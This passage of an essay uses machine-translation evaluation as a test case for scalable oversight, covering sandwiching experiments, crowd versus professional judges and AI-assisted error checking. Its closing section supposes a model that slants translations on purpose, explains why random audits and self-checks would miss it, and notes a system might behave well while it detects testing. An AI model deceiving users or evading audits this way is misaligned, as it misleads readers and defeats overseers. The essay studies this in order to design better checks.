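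Bowman and colleagues describe how a full experiment would work. The non-experts adjust the model and their methods until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts assess it only after that. If it has failed, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, so that people can use it on tasks where no expert exists.

Their own experiment was simpler. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. Existing answer keys took the place of experts.

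| | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than the people or the model alone. But the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done unusually well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a nurse with a Vietnamese leaflet never does. They still sometimes believed confident falsehoods. When the group vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

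In the story task, participants asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. A monolingual user can't check a translation this way. The nurse could ask which Vietnamese words meant "do not stop", but she couldn't tell whether the answer was correct. Her position is closer to the exam task, where the model's help added 18 percentage points, compared with 28 in the story task.

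Several translation experiments already resemble sandwiching. In one, Ki and colleagues gave English speakers various aids for judging Spanish translations that bilingual annotators had already labeled safe or unsafe. But the participants only accepted or rejected finished translations. In a full sandwiching experiment, they would also try to improve the translation system.

*Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes a tool that could help people check translations into a language they don't know. It marks words in the user's own language that the software may have mistranslated and lets the user correct the problem. It finds these words by measuring how much the probabilities of the translated words change when the numbers representing each source word are changed slightly. It detected mistranslations better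 than older methods that match each translated word to a source word. Users don't have to trust the model's own explanation, but the tool might still miss errors when the model is confidently wrong.

Sandwiching in French is also flawed because the experts are supposed to stay out until the end, but the model has already learned from millions of sentences that bilingual people translated. A language with very few paired texts would be a stricter test, though it may also have too few bilinguals to grade the results reliably, as seems to have happened with Maasai in the 2025 contest.

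### What cheap judges missed

Translation researchers once relied heavily on judges who couldn't evaluate the work properly. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines a 2018 claim that machine translation had matched human translation. It traces the claim to ratings by bilingual crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They rated sentences in isolation, so they couldn't see errors that only the surrounding text would reveal.

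The claim was that software had matched professional human translators of Chinese news into English. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much such results depend on the judges. They took human and machine translations from the 2020 contest and had crowd workers and professional translators rate them again, without knowing which were which. The table shows where the human translations ranked among about ten entries:

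| Judges and method | English to German (three human translations) | Chinese to English (two human translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Contest's own ratings | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th (the other was not rated) |
| Crowd workers, scale of 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, same scale | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals marking each error | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

For Chinese, the contest's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference in English and never used the Chinese source. Their ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the ranking from professionals who marked errors. The professionals gave five penalty points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The two human translations averaged 3.4 and 3.6 points per passage, and the best machine translation averaged 5.0.

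The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because both groups used the same scale and could see the source. The professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowd workers one, so chance affected the crowd's ranking more. In German, the crowd also ranked two human translations highest. The human translation it ranked fifth was a deliberately free rewording. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because those are easier to rate.

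These results no longer reflect how well machines translate. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had professional translators rate three English-to-Japanese translations side by side. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2 out of 100 and the human translation 81.3.

### How researchers judge translations now

Annotators in the 2025 contest saw the source, including any video, and were asked to mark errors before giving a score. Kocmi and colleagues used professional translators for some languages, such as Estonian and Korean, and a paid expert crowd for others, including Russian and Maasai.

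Even bilingual judges miss many errors when they hurry. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators reassess English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and found 4.7 errors on average, whereas the contest's annotators had spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. Other bilingual evaluators, who followed the contest's procedure but took about two and a half minutes, found 3.3. The evaluators' care therefore seems to matter more than the exact procedure, though some of the extra errors may be matters of taste.

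The professionals' ratings suggest that the best systems may now be more accurate than the human translator but less fluent. If so, a Russian reader who judged by fluency would this time choose the human translation, even though it was less accurate.

Careful checking is faster when annotators see several translations together. In the Japanese test, Zouhar and colleagues cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds by showing three translations at once instead of one, and the annotators disagreed less. An error in one translation can alert a reader to the same error in another. WMT, which runs the contest, planned to use side-by-side human evaluation for all systems in 2026.

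AI can also help bilingual judges, a modest form of scalable oversight. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance helped annotators find more errors, and other work in which correcting a machine's list of errors took up to 12% less time than starting from scratch. But software is still poor at finding errors on its own. In 2025, the best automatic judges scored 9% to 13% on a measure that reaches 100% only when a judge marks every wrong character and no correct ones. People scored 47%.

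Some developers train on AI judgments. *North Small Translate* reports that human labels barely improved Cohere's error detector, possibly because annotators had been inconsistent. Cohere used labels from a strong AI judge instead. This may produce a better detector, but the detector can also learn to miss the same errors as the judge.

### How far the comparison goes

Like people who oversee other AI work, monolingual users don't know the right answer, are tempted to judge output by its polish, and often get their help from another AI system. The main difference is that bilingual people can audit a sample of translations to find out whether a checking method works. This is much harder for other tasks because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, people who struggle to evaluate a task will also struggle to tell whether an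 oversight method has succeeded at it.

A translation has a source that largely determines what it should mean. If a translator and a reviewer disagree about a dose, they can look at the original. A plan for reorganising a company has no original, and its results may take years to appear and may have many causes. Oversight methods that work for translation could therefore fail on such a plan.

Translation is harder to check than some other AI work. A programmer can run code to see whether it crashes, and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but no program can establish that a translation is faithful. A method that let monolingual people reliably catch bad translations would be encouraging for overseeing AI on other tasks that lack an automatic test but have experts who can grade the results.

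### If a system slanted its translations on purpose

Most translation errors are accidents. When a model writes "once" for "once a day" in Spanish, the mistake serves no goal, so the next error will probably concern something else. A slanted system would make errors that all favour the same side. The slant could come from a government's instructions, a company's policy or a goal the model acquired in training. It can also be unintended, as it may have been when Instagram added "terrorists" to profiles containing the word "Palestinian".

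Slant in a translation can be hard to prove from any single sentence. The French word "militants" can mean "activists" or "militants", and in English the second sounds more violent. If a system used "activists" for one party's supporters and "militants" for another's, a dictionary would support each choice, but English readers would get a very different impression of the two parties.

Random audits are poor at catching slanted translations confined to a rare topic. Suppose a system translates 100,000 messages, of which 100 mention a certain politician, and slants 20 of those. A random sample of 598 messages would have only about an 11% chance of including any slanted ones. A bilingual auditor who suspected the politician was a target could instead read all 100 messages that mention the politician.

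Testers could also change one detail in the source text and see whether the wording of the translation changes. They could translate many French sentences about "militants" twice, once with each party's name. Suppose the wording differed in 40 pairs. If an unbiased system was equally likely to favour either side, it would give one particular party the harsher word in at least 30 of them only about once in 900 tests. Someone who reads only English could do much of this, because the comparison is between English sentences. They would still need French sentences to start with, and a system that detected the test might behave well until it was over.

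Asking the system to check itself would be much less useful. It could translate "militants" back into French as the original word, or explain convincingly why the harsher term was right. The tool by Sible and Chiang might not help either, because a system can have high confidence in a word it chose to mislead. A program from a rival developer that didn't share the slant would be a better check, for the same reason that each side in diplomacy brings its own interpreter.

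Debate might work better here than in Klingon. If one model claimed that the Spanish word "once" means "eleven", a monolingual judge could check a dictionary that neither model had written. The judge would find it much harder to decide between "activists" and "militants", because that dispute is about tone, and Christiano's objection still applies there.

Researchers could use sandwiching to find out which of these checks work. They could secretly instruct a translator to favour one party, give monolingual participants several tools and a reason to find the slant, and have bilingual graders count what the participants missed. Bowman and colleagues note that debate suits sandwiching partly because it gives even a normally helpful model a reason to mislead, which makes the test harder and more realistic. Some participants should get an honest translator, because people who expect a slant may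 report one that isn't there.
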